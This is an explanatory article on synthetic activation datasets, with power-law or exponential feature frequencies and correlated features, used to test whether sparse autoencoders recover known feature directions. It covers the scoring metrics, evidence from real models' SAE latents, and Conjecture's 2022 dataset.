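# Synthetic activation datasets with power-law feature frequencies and correlated features, and their use in testing sparse autoencoders

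## Why sparse autoencoders are tested on data with known features

A synthetic activation dataset is a collection of artificial vectors that resemble a neural network's internal state. Researchers build each vector by adding up directions they chose beforehand. They then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that tries to split a network's internal state into meaningful parts called features, and check whether it finds the directions they chose. They can't run this check on a real language model because they don't know its true features. In more realistic synthetic datasets, as in real networks, a few features are active often and most only rarely, and some tend to be active together.

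An activation is a network's internal state at one layer for one input, represented as a vector of numbers. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, an activation has 768 numbers. Interpreting them one at a time rarely works. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

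### Features, directions and superposition

Most work on this problem starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features, or properties of its input such as being in French, as directions in activation space. The activation is then roughly the sum of the directions for all the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, as early evidence. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The hypothesis only requires the step from features to activation to be linear, so a feature can depend on the text in a complicated way.

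A space of 768 dimensions has room for 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. In the proposed solution, called superposition, the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are nearly perpendicular but overlap a little. The overlap can be small in high-dimensional spaces, since two random unit vectors in D dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√D, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.036 in 768. But it causes interference, because when one feature fires, a measurement along any overlapping direction picks up some of it. The interference is tolerable only while few features fire at once, so superposition depends on sparsity. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition to the overlap: some decoder must still be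 able to recover the feature values to a stated accuracy. Without this condition, any number of directions squeezed into a plane would count as superposition.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to undo superposition. It has L units, called latents, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. For an activation x it computes

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_L d_L + b_dec

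The encoder, W_enc with its bias, turns x into one number per latent, and the function σ sets most of those numbers to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ by adding up the directions of the latents that remain. Each direction dⱼ is a column of W_dec and serves as the SAE's candidate for a feature direction. In the general form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give, training reduces the loss

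‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z) + αL_aux

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, S(z) is a penalty on latent activity, and L_aux is an optional term that keeps latents from going permanently silent, or "dead".

The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 SAE uses a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and penalises the sum of the latent values. Shrinking those values lowers the penalty, so its reconstructions tend to be too small in magnitude. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK selects the largest latents across a whole batch, so the average is still k but some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A Matryoshka SAE, usually built on BatchTopK, orders its latents and divides them into nested groups,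 such as the first few hundred, the first few thousand and all of them. Each group is trained to reconstruct the activation by itself, which pushes common, general features into the early latents.

### Good reconstruction, no answer key

None of these losses includes the true features. Training rewards a dictionary that reconstructs activations from few latents, in the hope that only the right dictionary can do so. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations and spent a long time looking for a metric that would show whether the method was working, but found nothing satisfactory.

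There are good reasons to distrust reconstruction as a stand-in for feature recovery. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier measurements in which standard SAEs, trained on identical data from different random starting points, sometimes shared only 30% of their features. Each run may have found different real features, or one or both may have found artefacts, and reconstruction error cannot distinguish these cases. Other metrics have similar limits. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar SAE quality metrics for trained networks and for networks with random weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of an SAE at random values, or held them close to random, and still got 0.87 on an automated interpretability score, against 0.90 for full training.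 A high score on the usual metrics is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. SAEs may still learn something, since the remaining parts of those SAEs were trained, and Shi and colleagues point to a causal test on which a frozen decoder did markedly worse.

Song and colleagues use a classical uniqueness theorem that applies when no two sufficiently sparse codes produce the same activation and the data cover enough combinations of features. Any dictionary that reconstructs the data perfectly at that sparsity is then the true one, apart from order and scale. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which even an SAE with too few latents recovers true directions. But whether a language model's activations meet such conditions depends on the model's features, which are unknown.

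In synthetic data, the true features are known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses such data to test metrics as well as SAEs, on the grounds that an SAE's true quality can be computed only with a synthetic model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its features really are linear directions, so an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is weaker evidence, because real activations may be harder in ways the benchmark doesn't include.

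### The common generator

Nearly all the datasets use one formula, which Korznikov and colleagues write as

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

The sum runs over N ground-truth features. The direction of feature i is fᵢ, the switch bᵢ is 1 if the feature fires in this sample and 0 if it does not, and cᵢ is its strength when it fires. To turn the formula into a dataset, a researcher has to make five choices:

1. The directions fᵢ. Most datasets draw them at random from the unit sphere. The ratio of N to the dimension D then governs how crowded the space is.
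2. The firing probabilities pᵢ, meaning the share of samples in which bᵢ = 1. They can all be equal, or they can follow a power law, pᵢ = C·rᵢ^(−α), where rᵢ is the feature's rank. At α = 0 all features are equally common. At α = 1 the hundredth feature fires a hundredth as often as the first. The probabilities add up to the expected L0, the average number of features active per sample.
3. The joint firing pattern of the bᵢ. Two features that each fire in 10% of samples coincide in 1% of them if they are independent, in 10% if they always fire together, and in none if they exclude each other. The firing probabilities alone leave this open.
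4. The magnitudes cᵢ. A log-normal distribution centred near 1 is common, as is a Gaussian with its negative values set to zero.
5. Any bias or noise: a constant vector added to every sample, or a random error. Many datasets have neither.

The SAE gets only x. The researcher keeps the directions, switches and magnitudes for marking.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case can be worked out by hand. Following an example in Shi and colleagues, it has three features, represented by unit vectors in a plane at 120° to one another: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair therefore has a cosine similarity of −0.5. If each feature fires independently with probability 0.1, then 72.9% of samples contain no features, 24.3% contain one, 2.7% contain two and 0.1% contain all three.

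Suppose f₁ fires alone with strength 2, so that x = (2, 0). A simple encoder takes the dot product of x with each feature's direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, leaving 2, 0 and 0, the true strengths of the three features. This encoder can recover three features from two dimensions without error as long as only one fires at a time.

Now let f₁ fire with strength 2 and f₂ with strength 1. The activation is (1.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the encoder outputs 1.5 for f₁ and misses f₂. If at most two features can fire, with positive strengths, 2f₁ + f₂ is the only combination that gives this point, and a search run for this sample alone would find it. Better encoder weights cannot fix the problem for every pair. Weights that read f₂ correctly when f₁ is also firing must give 1 for f₂ and 0 for f₁. Since f₃ = −f₁ − f₂, they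 give −1 for f₃, so they give the wrong strength for f₂ whenever f₂ and f₃ fire together. The loss from using one quick encoder for all samples instead of a separate search for each is the "amortisation gap" in the title of *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). If all three features fire with equal strength, x is zero and no method can distinguish the sample from an empty one.

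The joint firing pattern can interfere with recovering the true features more than the overlap does. If every pᵢ stays at 0.1 but f₁ and f₂ always fire together, both with strength 1, neither appears alone in the data. A single latent pointing along f₁ + f₂ then reconstructs their contribution perfectly with one active latent where the true dictionary uses two, so training for sparsity favours the merged latent over the two true features.

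### Where the recipe came from

The formula predates SAEs and comes from dictionary learning, the branch of signal processing that looks for a set of directions such that every signal in a collection can be built from only a few of them. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) studied when minimising the sum of absolute coefficients, a precursor of the L1 penalty in SAEs, recovers the dictionary that generated the data. They drew the coefficients from a Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which each coefficient is zero with some probability and otherwise drawn from a Gaussian. They counted a dictionary as recovered even if its directions were reordered or had flipped signs, because neither change can be detected from the data.

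They proved that a basis whose directions overlap little is very probably a local minimum of the criterion, given a number of samples that grows only slightly faster than the number of directions. The theorem covers bases, which have exactly as many directions as dimensions, so it does not apply to superposition. Their simulation used only two directions in a plane, with a hundred random draws per setting. When p was small, errors were rare as long as the cosine between the two directions stayed below about 1 − p.

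Elhage and colleagues introduced synthetic features to the study of neural networks because they had no ground truth for real ones. Each feature in their inputs was zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The features were independent and, in most experiments, had the same S. They then trained a small network to compress these inputs into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. With five features, two dimensions and dense inputs, the network represented two features at right angles and dropped the other three. With sparse inputs, it represented more than two by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The network learned these directions during training, and the experiment tested whether superposition would appear at all. In datasets for testing SAEs, the directions are fixed in advance so that researchers can check whether an SAE recovers them.

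### Scoring the answer

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average activation. If features fire independently, feature i contributes pᵢE[cᵢ²] − pᵢ²E[cᵢ]² to the total variance, where pᵢ is its probability of firing and cᵢ is its strength when it fires. If its strength is always 1, this becomes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so a feature that fires in one sample in ten contributes about 900 times as much variance as one that fires in one sample in ten thousand. Under a long-tailed distribution, an SAE can therefore miss most of the features and lose little explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues saw about 71% explained variance from three SAE designs that had recovered only 7–9% of the features.

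Recovery scores compare directions. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) finds the closest learned direction for each true feature and averages the results:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

Its use for SAEs goes back to *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which the AI safety company Conjecture posted in December 2022. A common variant counts the features whose highest cosine similarity passes a cutoff such as 0.8.

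The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent to match only one feature:

MCC = (1/min(L, N)) Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ |cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)|

The sum runs over the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, found with the standard Hungarian algorithm. Song and colleagues took the score from independent component analysis, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it in the same form.

The difference matters when an SAE learns something twice. Take three perpendicular features and an SAE with three latents. Two latents have both learned f₁, and the third points halfway between f₂ and f₃. The cosines are:

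| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d₃ | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

MMCS matches d₃ to two features and doesn't use the duplicate, so it equals (1 + 0.71 + 0.71)/3 = 0.80. MCC requires one-to-one matching, so d₃ can be matched to only one of those features. The other is matched to the duplicate of f₁, with a cosine of 0, which lowers MCC to (1 + 0.71 + 0)/3 = 0.57.

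Duplicate latents lower MCC only when they leave other features without a latent. If the SAE has six latents, two perfect copies of each of the three features, both scores are 1, because MCC leaves out the surplus latents and divides by the smaller of L and N. For such cases, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, which is the number of different features that are some latent's best match, divided by the number of latents. In this example, uniqueness is 3/6, or 0.5.

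Papers use the name MCC for different scores, which can mislead anyone comparing their results. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* applies it to the predicted latent values. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, also use it for the correlation between true and learned coefficients, and call the matched score for directions decoder cosine similarity, or DCS. From here on, MCC means the score for directions unless the text mentions coefficients.

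The last score asks whether a latent fires at the right times. Match each latent to its closest feature and treat it as a detector. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature was really present, recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent caught, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature fires in 100 of 10,000 samples, and its latent fires in 90 of those and in 60 others. Precision is then 0.6, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72. Plain accuracy would be 99.3%, but it is nearly useless here because a latent that never fired would get 99%.

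An SAE can learn good directions and still detect features badly, and the three features in the plane give an extreme example. Suppose only one feature fires at a time and the SAE learns the three directions backwards, dⱼ = −fⱼ. Since f₁ = −f₂ − f₃, it can rebuild f₁ exactly from d₂ and d₃, and likewise for the others. A ReLU encoder with weights −2fⱼ does this. Explained variance is 1, and MCC is also 1 because it takes absolute values and so ignores sign. MMCS keeps the sign and is 0.5. Yet d₁ fires whenever f₂ or f₃ is present and never when f₁ is, so its F1 as a detector of f₁ is 0. Without knowing the true features, the only visible sign of trouble would be that each active feature switches on two latents, where the true dictionary needs one. A strong enough sparsity penalty would rule this solution out. Conjecture found in practice that with too weak an L1 penalty, its autoencoders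 reached a low reconstruction loss but recovered the true features poorly.

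## How often features fire, and which fire together, in real models

Researchers usually justify giving synthetic features long-tailed frequencies and correlated firing by arguing that features in real language models have both. Nobody can count how often a model's true features fire, so most of the evidence comes from counting how often SAE latents fire.

### How often latents fire

The measurement is simple. Run a trained SAE over a large amount of text, count the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which each latent fires, and sort the latents from most to least frequent. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed open SAEs this way and fitted the curve

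p_r = C / (r + β)^α

where r is a latent's rank. This is Zipf's law, the power law best known from word counts, with an offset β that flattens the top of the curve. For activations with 768 dimensions, as in the small language model GPT-2 Small, α came out at about 1.0 and β at about 6.8. The fit had an R² of 0.982, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000.

The curve needs the offset because a pure power law can give firing probabilities above 1. In the GPT-2 Small SAEs that Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied in 2024, about 30 latents were active per token in the wider SAEs, the widest of which had 49,152 latents. Under a pure power law with α = 1, the firing probabilities of 49,152 latents add up to 30 only if the most common one fires with probability 2.6. With Ayonrinde's offset, the top three would fire on 44%, 39% and 35% of tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse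 autoencoders* (2024) reports about 40%, 35% and 30% for the densest latents in a range of GPT-2 Small SAEs. This is only a rough check because the numbers come from different SAEs, but the fitted curve seems about right even for the most frequent latents.

The curve fits worse beyond rank 20,000, where latents fire less often than it predicts. Ayonrinde attributes this to training, because a latent that rarely fires gets few updates, becomes less useful and then fires even less. The paper adds a loss term to give such latents more training. One of its SAE designs also sets each latent's number of firings from a Zipf curve, so an SAE trained that way can't count as evidence for the curve. But the frequencies of real features might also fall faster than a power law at the rare end, and the poor fit is consistent with both explanations.

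In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) counted how often latents fired in a series of SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The SAEs had between 16,384 and 524,288 latents. In wider SAEs, most latents fired less often. Much of this shift occurred because all the SAEs had an L0 of about 50, so the average firing rate had to fall from 0.3% in the narrowest to 0.01% in the widest. A separate cluster of extremely frequent latents did not shift with width.

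Even with a sample of about 20 million tokens, rates in the far tail are hard to estimate. A latent measured at one firing per million tokens has fired only about 20 times, and those firings may not be independent. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, found that words recur in bursts separated by long gaps, a pattern that Zipf's law does not predict. If latents behave the same way, most of the 20 firings could come from two or three documents, and the true rate could be quite different from the measured one.

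### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

The cluster of very frequent latents conflicts with the assumption that features are sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, are by-products of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared again. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, which is good evidence that something in the model's activations is dense.

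Sun and colleagues also identified what many of these latents do. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context. Position matters for almost every prediction, so it makes sense that a model would represent it almost all the time. Other latents, late in the network, raise or lower the probability of every token that starts with a given letter. The latent for R fires on 16% of tokens.

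Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues think each pair represents a single line in activation space. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that takes both signs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes similar pairs but conjectures that they are optimisation failures, in which the less frequent latent cancels spurious activity in the other. The ablation experiment favours Sun and colleagues' view that dense latents are real, but it doesn't directly test what the pairs are for. If they are also right about the pairs, two measured latents can represent one feature that is nearly always on and changes sign. The usual synthetic generator has no such feature, because its features are mostly off and have positive strengths.

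Some SAEs have no dense latents. Lieberum and colleagues note that earlier work did not find the cluster in Gated SAEs, which decide whether a latent fires separately from estimating how strongly it fires. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the newer Gemma 3 models with a penalty on high-frequency latents. Firing rates over 50,000 sequences were again long-tailed, but an aggressive version of the penalty could eliminate every latent with a firing rate above 10%. This is consistent with the ablation result, since an SAE trained with such a penalty may leave the dense subspace out of its reconstruction or divide it among rarer latents. The top of a measured frequency curve therefore depends on how the SAE was trained.

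### Counts of words and concepts

There are also arguments for long tails that don't rely on SAEs. The r-th most common word in a language appears roughly 1/r times as often as the most common one, so features that respond to particular words should have long-tailed frequencies too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the features in their benchmark Zipfian frequencies and count this among its realistic characteristics. A second argument is that some concepts are far more frequent than others in web-scale pretraining data, a finding Choi and colleagues cite from Udandarao and colleagues (2024).

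Neither argument gives an exponent for features. A feature that fires on every animal name is as frequent as all the animal names together, so grouping words into broader features changes the frequency curve. Features for position or syntax don't correspond to entries in a word list. A concept's frequency in a dataset also isn't the same as the share of tokens on which a model represents it. Choi and colleagues, who tried exponents from 0 to 1, concede that it is unclear which of their settings best reflects real activations.

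In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the frequencies of latents and words. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on text-retrieval models, which turn documents and queries into vectors for search, and counted how often each latent occurred across all of MS MARCO, a large search collection. The distribution was roughly Zipfian. After a group of extremely common latents, the curve was less steep than the one for words, which suggests an exponent below 1 over that range. When they had a language model sort the latents by type, about a third responded to particular words and most of the others to broad topics. So the argument from words applies to only some latents, at least in retrieval models.

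### Which latents fire together

Two latents can fire together often just because both are common, so they count as correlated only if they fire together more or less often than independent latents would. Independent latents with firing probabilities p_i and p_j fire together at a rate of p_i·p_j. Clarke and colleagues compared observed rates with this baseline for SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 49,152 latents, and for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The observed rates were more spread out than independence predicts. Many pairs fired together much less often than expected, and some did so more often.

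The evidence that some latents fire together more often than chance is stronger than the evidence that others do so less often. In the widest GPT-2 SAE, with 30 latents active per token, the average latent fires on 0.06% of tokens. In a sample of 2 million tokens, about the size Clarke and colleagues used, two average, independent latents would be expected to fire together only 0.8 times. For such a pair, a count of zero is almost no evidence that the latents tend not to fire together, but a count of 50 would be strong evidence of correlation.

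They then linked latents that often fire together and looked for clusters. They measured this by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They set the similarity cutoff so that no cluster had more than 200 latents, which left most latents without any links. They conclude from this that most latents are independent and a small fraction form clusters. The clusters seem real, but the unlinked latents may not be independent, because the cutoff removed a very large number of weak links.

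Many of the clusters make sense. In one from Gemma 2 2B, a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" fire together on "most of". In another, from GPT-2 Small, each day of the week has its own latent, and another latent fires with it when the token has no space before the day's name. Other clusters appear where the text is ambiguous, for example when "how" could begin a question or express a degree. A dataset in which features fire independently lacks these meaningful combinations.

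In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied co-occurrence at a much coarser scale. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired in the same 256-token block. When they divided the latents into two groups by co-occurrence, they got one for code and mathematics and one for English text. Dividing the latents into three groups mainly split the English group into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

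They also tested whether latents that fire together point in similar directions. Groups based on co-occurrence agreed with groups based on cosine similarity 954 standard deviations more than expected by chance. A classifier that predicted a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction did 74 standard deviations better than the same classifier given random directions. These results rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the link is. With thousands of latents, even a modest link can be this statistically significant. Most synthetic datasets have no such link, because their makers draw the directions at random, regardless of which features fire together.

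Whether two latents co-occur depends on the size of the window. In a synthetic dataset, correlated features fire in the same activation, and so on the same token. Two latents for algebra and geometry might never fire on the same token but still fire in the same 256-token block of nearly every mathematics text. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds separate co-occurrence graphs for sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters of textbooks, and a pair of latents can be linked at one level but not another. Of the two main studies, only the one by Clarke and colleagues counts co-occurrence on single tokens, so it is the better guide to what a synthetic dataset should imitate.

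The measure matters as well, especially for hierarchies, where a child feature can fire only when its parent does. Li and colleagues found that co-occurrence matched direction best when they used the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables:

φ = (p_ij − p_i p_j) / √( p_i(1 − p_i) p_j(1 − p_j) )

Here p_ij is the share of samples in which both fire. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of tokens and its child on 0.1%, always together with the parent. They coincide ten times as often as independent features would, yet φ is only 0.09 and the Jaccard similarity is 0.01. Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard partly to discount pairs like this one, in which one latent fires whenever the other does. That suits a search for clusters, but it means neither study provides much evidence about how common hierarchies are.

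### Measuring features with the tool under test

Clarke and colleagues found fewer and smaller clusters in wider SAEs, and latent firing rates also depend on width. The features of GPT-2 Small don't change with the SAE's width, so at least part of what these studies measure comes from the SAE. This makes the argument for realistic synthetic data partly circular, because researchers use synthetic data out of distrust that SAEs find the true features, and then take the frequencies and correlations for that data from SAEs.

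An SAE can distort these statistics by splitting a feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a mathematics latent that splits in a wider SAE into latents for algebra, geometry and so on, and shows that such splitting is not robust. Suppose a single feature fires on 5% of tokens, and an SAE covers it with five latents, each firing on a different 1% of tokens. The data then appear to contain five rarer, mutually exclusive features. In what the paper calls absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some tokens because a more specific latent fires in its place. A parent and child feature that always fire together in the model can then appear to be negatively correlated.

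Merging has the opposite effect, because when an SAE gives a single latent to two features that always fire together, their perfect correlation disappears from the measurements. The SAE training method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) recovers all the features in synthetic data only while their co-occurrence stays below a critical threshold. SAEs may therefore be least reliable for measuring correlation when it is strong.

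SAEs also miss features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with long-tailed feature frequencies, and the SAEs found almost only the most frequent features. If SAEs on language models do the same, the rare latents in a measured frequency distribution may not be the model's rare features. This is a problem for Korznikov and colleagues' dataset, because they justify its long tail by pointing to the latents in Gemma Scope.

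I would not throw the measurements out, though.

Word and concept counts, which don't depend on SAEs, also point to very uneven frequencies. The ablation by Sun and colleagues compares SAEs with each other under controlled changes to the activations, so it is harder to explain away than a raw count. Together these make a good case that real features differ enormously in frequency. The case for any particular exponent or strength of correlation is much weaker, which is a reason to test SAEs under several settings. To calibrate the measurements, researchers could also train an SAE on synthetic features with known frequencies, count how often its latents fire, and compare the measured curve with the true one.

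### Exponential, log-uniform and power-law decay

Since the measurements don't settle the shape of the tail, dataset builders have used different ones. Under exponential decay, each feature fires a fixed percentage less often than the feature ranked just above it:

p_r = A·q^(r−1), with q below 1

Taking logarithms gives ln p_r = ln A + (r − 1)·ln q, so the values of ln p are evenly spaced. Some datasets instead draw each probability log-uniformly, choosing ln p uniformly between two limits. When many such values of ln p are sorted, they are also evenly spaced on average, so the two methods give the same distribution of frequencies apart from random variation. Each tenfold range of probability contains the same number of features, and the density of features at probability p is proportional to 1/p.

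A power law distributes them differently. If p = C·r^(−α), then the feature with probability p has rank r = (p/C)^(−1/α), which is also the number of features at least that frequent. Differentiating with respect to p gives the density:

density of features at p ∝ p^(−(1 + 1/α))

At α = 1, the density is proportional to p^(−2), so each tenfold range of p contains ten times as many features as the range above it. Of a thousand features, roughly 10 are in the most common range, 90 in the next, and 900 in the rarest. At α = 0.5, the density is proportional to p^(−3), and each range contains a hundred times as many features as the one above it. As α grows, the density approaches 1/p, the log-uniform case.

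On a histogram with a logarithmic frequency axis, log-uniform features would be spread evenly, while power-law features would be concentrated at the low-frequency end. Neither distribution has a separate high-frequency cluster like the one in the Gemma Scope histograms, so a dataset builder who wants dense features has to add them separately.

### A thousand features with the same L0

An example with 1,000 independently firing features and an L0 of 5 shows how much the choice of frequency distribution matters. The L0 can't be much higher, because at α = 1 the firing probabilities add up to 7.5 times the largest one, which can't exceed 1. The exponential law is set so that the most common feature fires 1,000 times as often as the rarest, the same ratio as under the power law with α = 1. The last column gives the number of samples needed for the rarest feature to fire 1,000 times on average.

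| Frequency law | Commonest | Rank 100 | Rank 500 | Rarest | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 200,000 |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 8.1% | 0.81% | 0.36% | 0.26% | 391,000 |
| Power law, α = 1 | 67% | 0.67% | 0.13% | 0.067% | 1.5 million |
| Exponential | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.11% | 0.0034% | 29 million |

The exponential law needs 19 times as many samples as the power law with α = 1, even though both have the same L0 and the same ratio between the frequencies of the most common and rarest features. This is because the power law falls much more steeply at the start. Its ten most common features account for 39% of all firings, compared with only 7% under the exponential law, where a few hundred features fire at similar rates. With the firings spread over so many features, the most common can fire in only 3.4% of samples if L0 is to stay at 5, and the rarest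 fires a thousandth as often. Under the exponential law, 429 of the 1,000 features are rarer than the rarest feature under the power law.

If all features fire equally often, 200,000 samples are enough for each to fire 1,000 times. With the same number of samples, the rarest feature would fire about 134 times under the power law with α = 1 and about 7 times under the exponential law. An SAE may fail to find that feature because it fired too few times in the training data. At α = 1 and the same L0, it takes 1.5 million samples for the rarest of 1,000 features to fire 1,000 times, and about 240 million for the rarest of 100,000.

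## The first dataset with decaying frequencies and correlated features (2022)

The first synthetic dataset meant to give SAEs both long-tailed frequencies and correlated features had feature frequencies that decayed exponentially. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described it in a December 2022 Conjecture post, the first to score SAEs by MMCS. They wanted to know whether a simple autoencoder could recover known features from superposition. They thought it might instead learn wrong directions that still reconstructed the data well. In the comments, an Anthropic researcher working on the same method wrote that their team had so far tried only synthetic data with equal frequencies and no correlations.

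### How the dataset is built

The dataset has 512 ground-truth features in 256 dimensions, and an average of five are active per sample. The feature directions are random points on the unit sphere, so two typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06. An active feature has a strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

Most of the work goes into deciding which features fire:

1. Draw 512 numbers, g₁ to g₅₁₂, from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero. Its covariance matrix is random but fixed, and it makes some of the numbers tend to rise and fall together.
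2. Turn each number into uᵢ = Φ(gᵢ), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below gᵢ. A gᵢ of 0 gives 0.5, and a gᵢ of 1 gives 0.84. If gᵢ has a variance of 1, every value of uᵢ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. Multiply uᵢ by 0.99^i, so that features later in the list get lower values.
4. Rescale all the values by the same factor so that they add up to 5. The result is the firing probability: pᵢ = 5·uᵢ·0.99^i / Σⱼ uⱼ·0.99^j.
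5. Toss a separate biased coin for each feature, which fires with probability pᵢ.

If every uᵢ had its average value of 0.5, the first feature would fire in 5% of samples and the last in 0.03%, a ratio of about 170. The frequency halves every 69 features, so the first 69 account for half of all firings and the last 256 for 7%.

### Do the features really fire together?

One commenter doubted that this procedure produces correlated features. Given the probabilities of two features, the coin tosses in step 5 are independent, so knowing that one feature fired doesn't help predict whether the other did. Sharkey agreed. But the features could still be correlated if their probabilities change from one activation to the next. The post describes taking a single sample from the normal distribution, which could mean one for the whole dataset or one for each activation.

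If Conjecture drew the probabilities once, all the features fire independently, and the covariance matrix affects only which features are common. The draw makes the frequencies more irregular. For example, a feature at position 1 with a uᵢ of 0.1 would fire in about 1% of samples, and a feature at position 100 with a uᵢ of 0.9 in about 3.3%.

If Conjecture redrew the probabilities for every activation, some correlation remains, but it is weak. Take the most favourable case, two features whose values of u are always equal, and treat the rescaling factor as constant. Their probabilities are then a₁u and a₂u, where a₁ and a₂ are constants, and they fire together with probability a₁a₂E[u²]. Independent features with the same frequencies would do so with probability a₁a₂E[u]². The ratio is

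E[u²] / E[u]² = (1/3) / (1/4) = 4/3

Two such features that each fire in 1% of samples would fire together in 1.33 of every 10,000 samples, compared with 1 by chance and 100 if they always fired together. Their phi coefficient is only 0.003. A more ordinary pair, whose normal draws have a correlation of 0.5, would fire together 1.16 times as often as expected by chance.

The ratio of 4/3 assumes that each gᵢ has variance 1. A larger variance would push u towards 0 and 1 and raise the ratio, but never above 2, because u averages 0.5 and can't exceed 1. Rescaling each sample separately can also remove correlation. If all 512 values of u rose and fell together, step 4 would divide out the shared change and leave the features independent.

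Conjecture's code would show which procedure it used, but that code is proprietary, according to *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, posted in June 2023. The replicators published their own reimplementation, partly written by Pierre Peigné, but it can't show which procedure Conjecture used.

Either way, the features fire almost independently, so Conjecture's results are evidence about uneven frequencies, not correlation. The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso controls correlation much more directly because it uses a Gaussian copula, in which the correlated draws determine which features fire.

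### What the autoencoders recovered

Conjecture trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and fixed the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, an SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its latent activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. In the basic experiment, the SAE had 512 latents, one for each true feature.

These SAEs recovered the true directions when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. A weaker penalty let too many latents fire, and a stronger one switched off necessary latents. An untrained SAE with 512 random directions would score about 0.19 on MMCS in this space, so high scores can't be due to chance. MMCS weights every feature equally, however rarely it fires, so a score near 1 means the SAE recovered the rare features as well as the common ones.

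Conjecture also tried other dictionary sizes, with the L1 coefficient fixed at 0.1. SAEs with one to eight times as many latents as features still recovered almost all the features. MMCS fell slowly as the dictionary grew.

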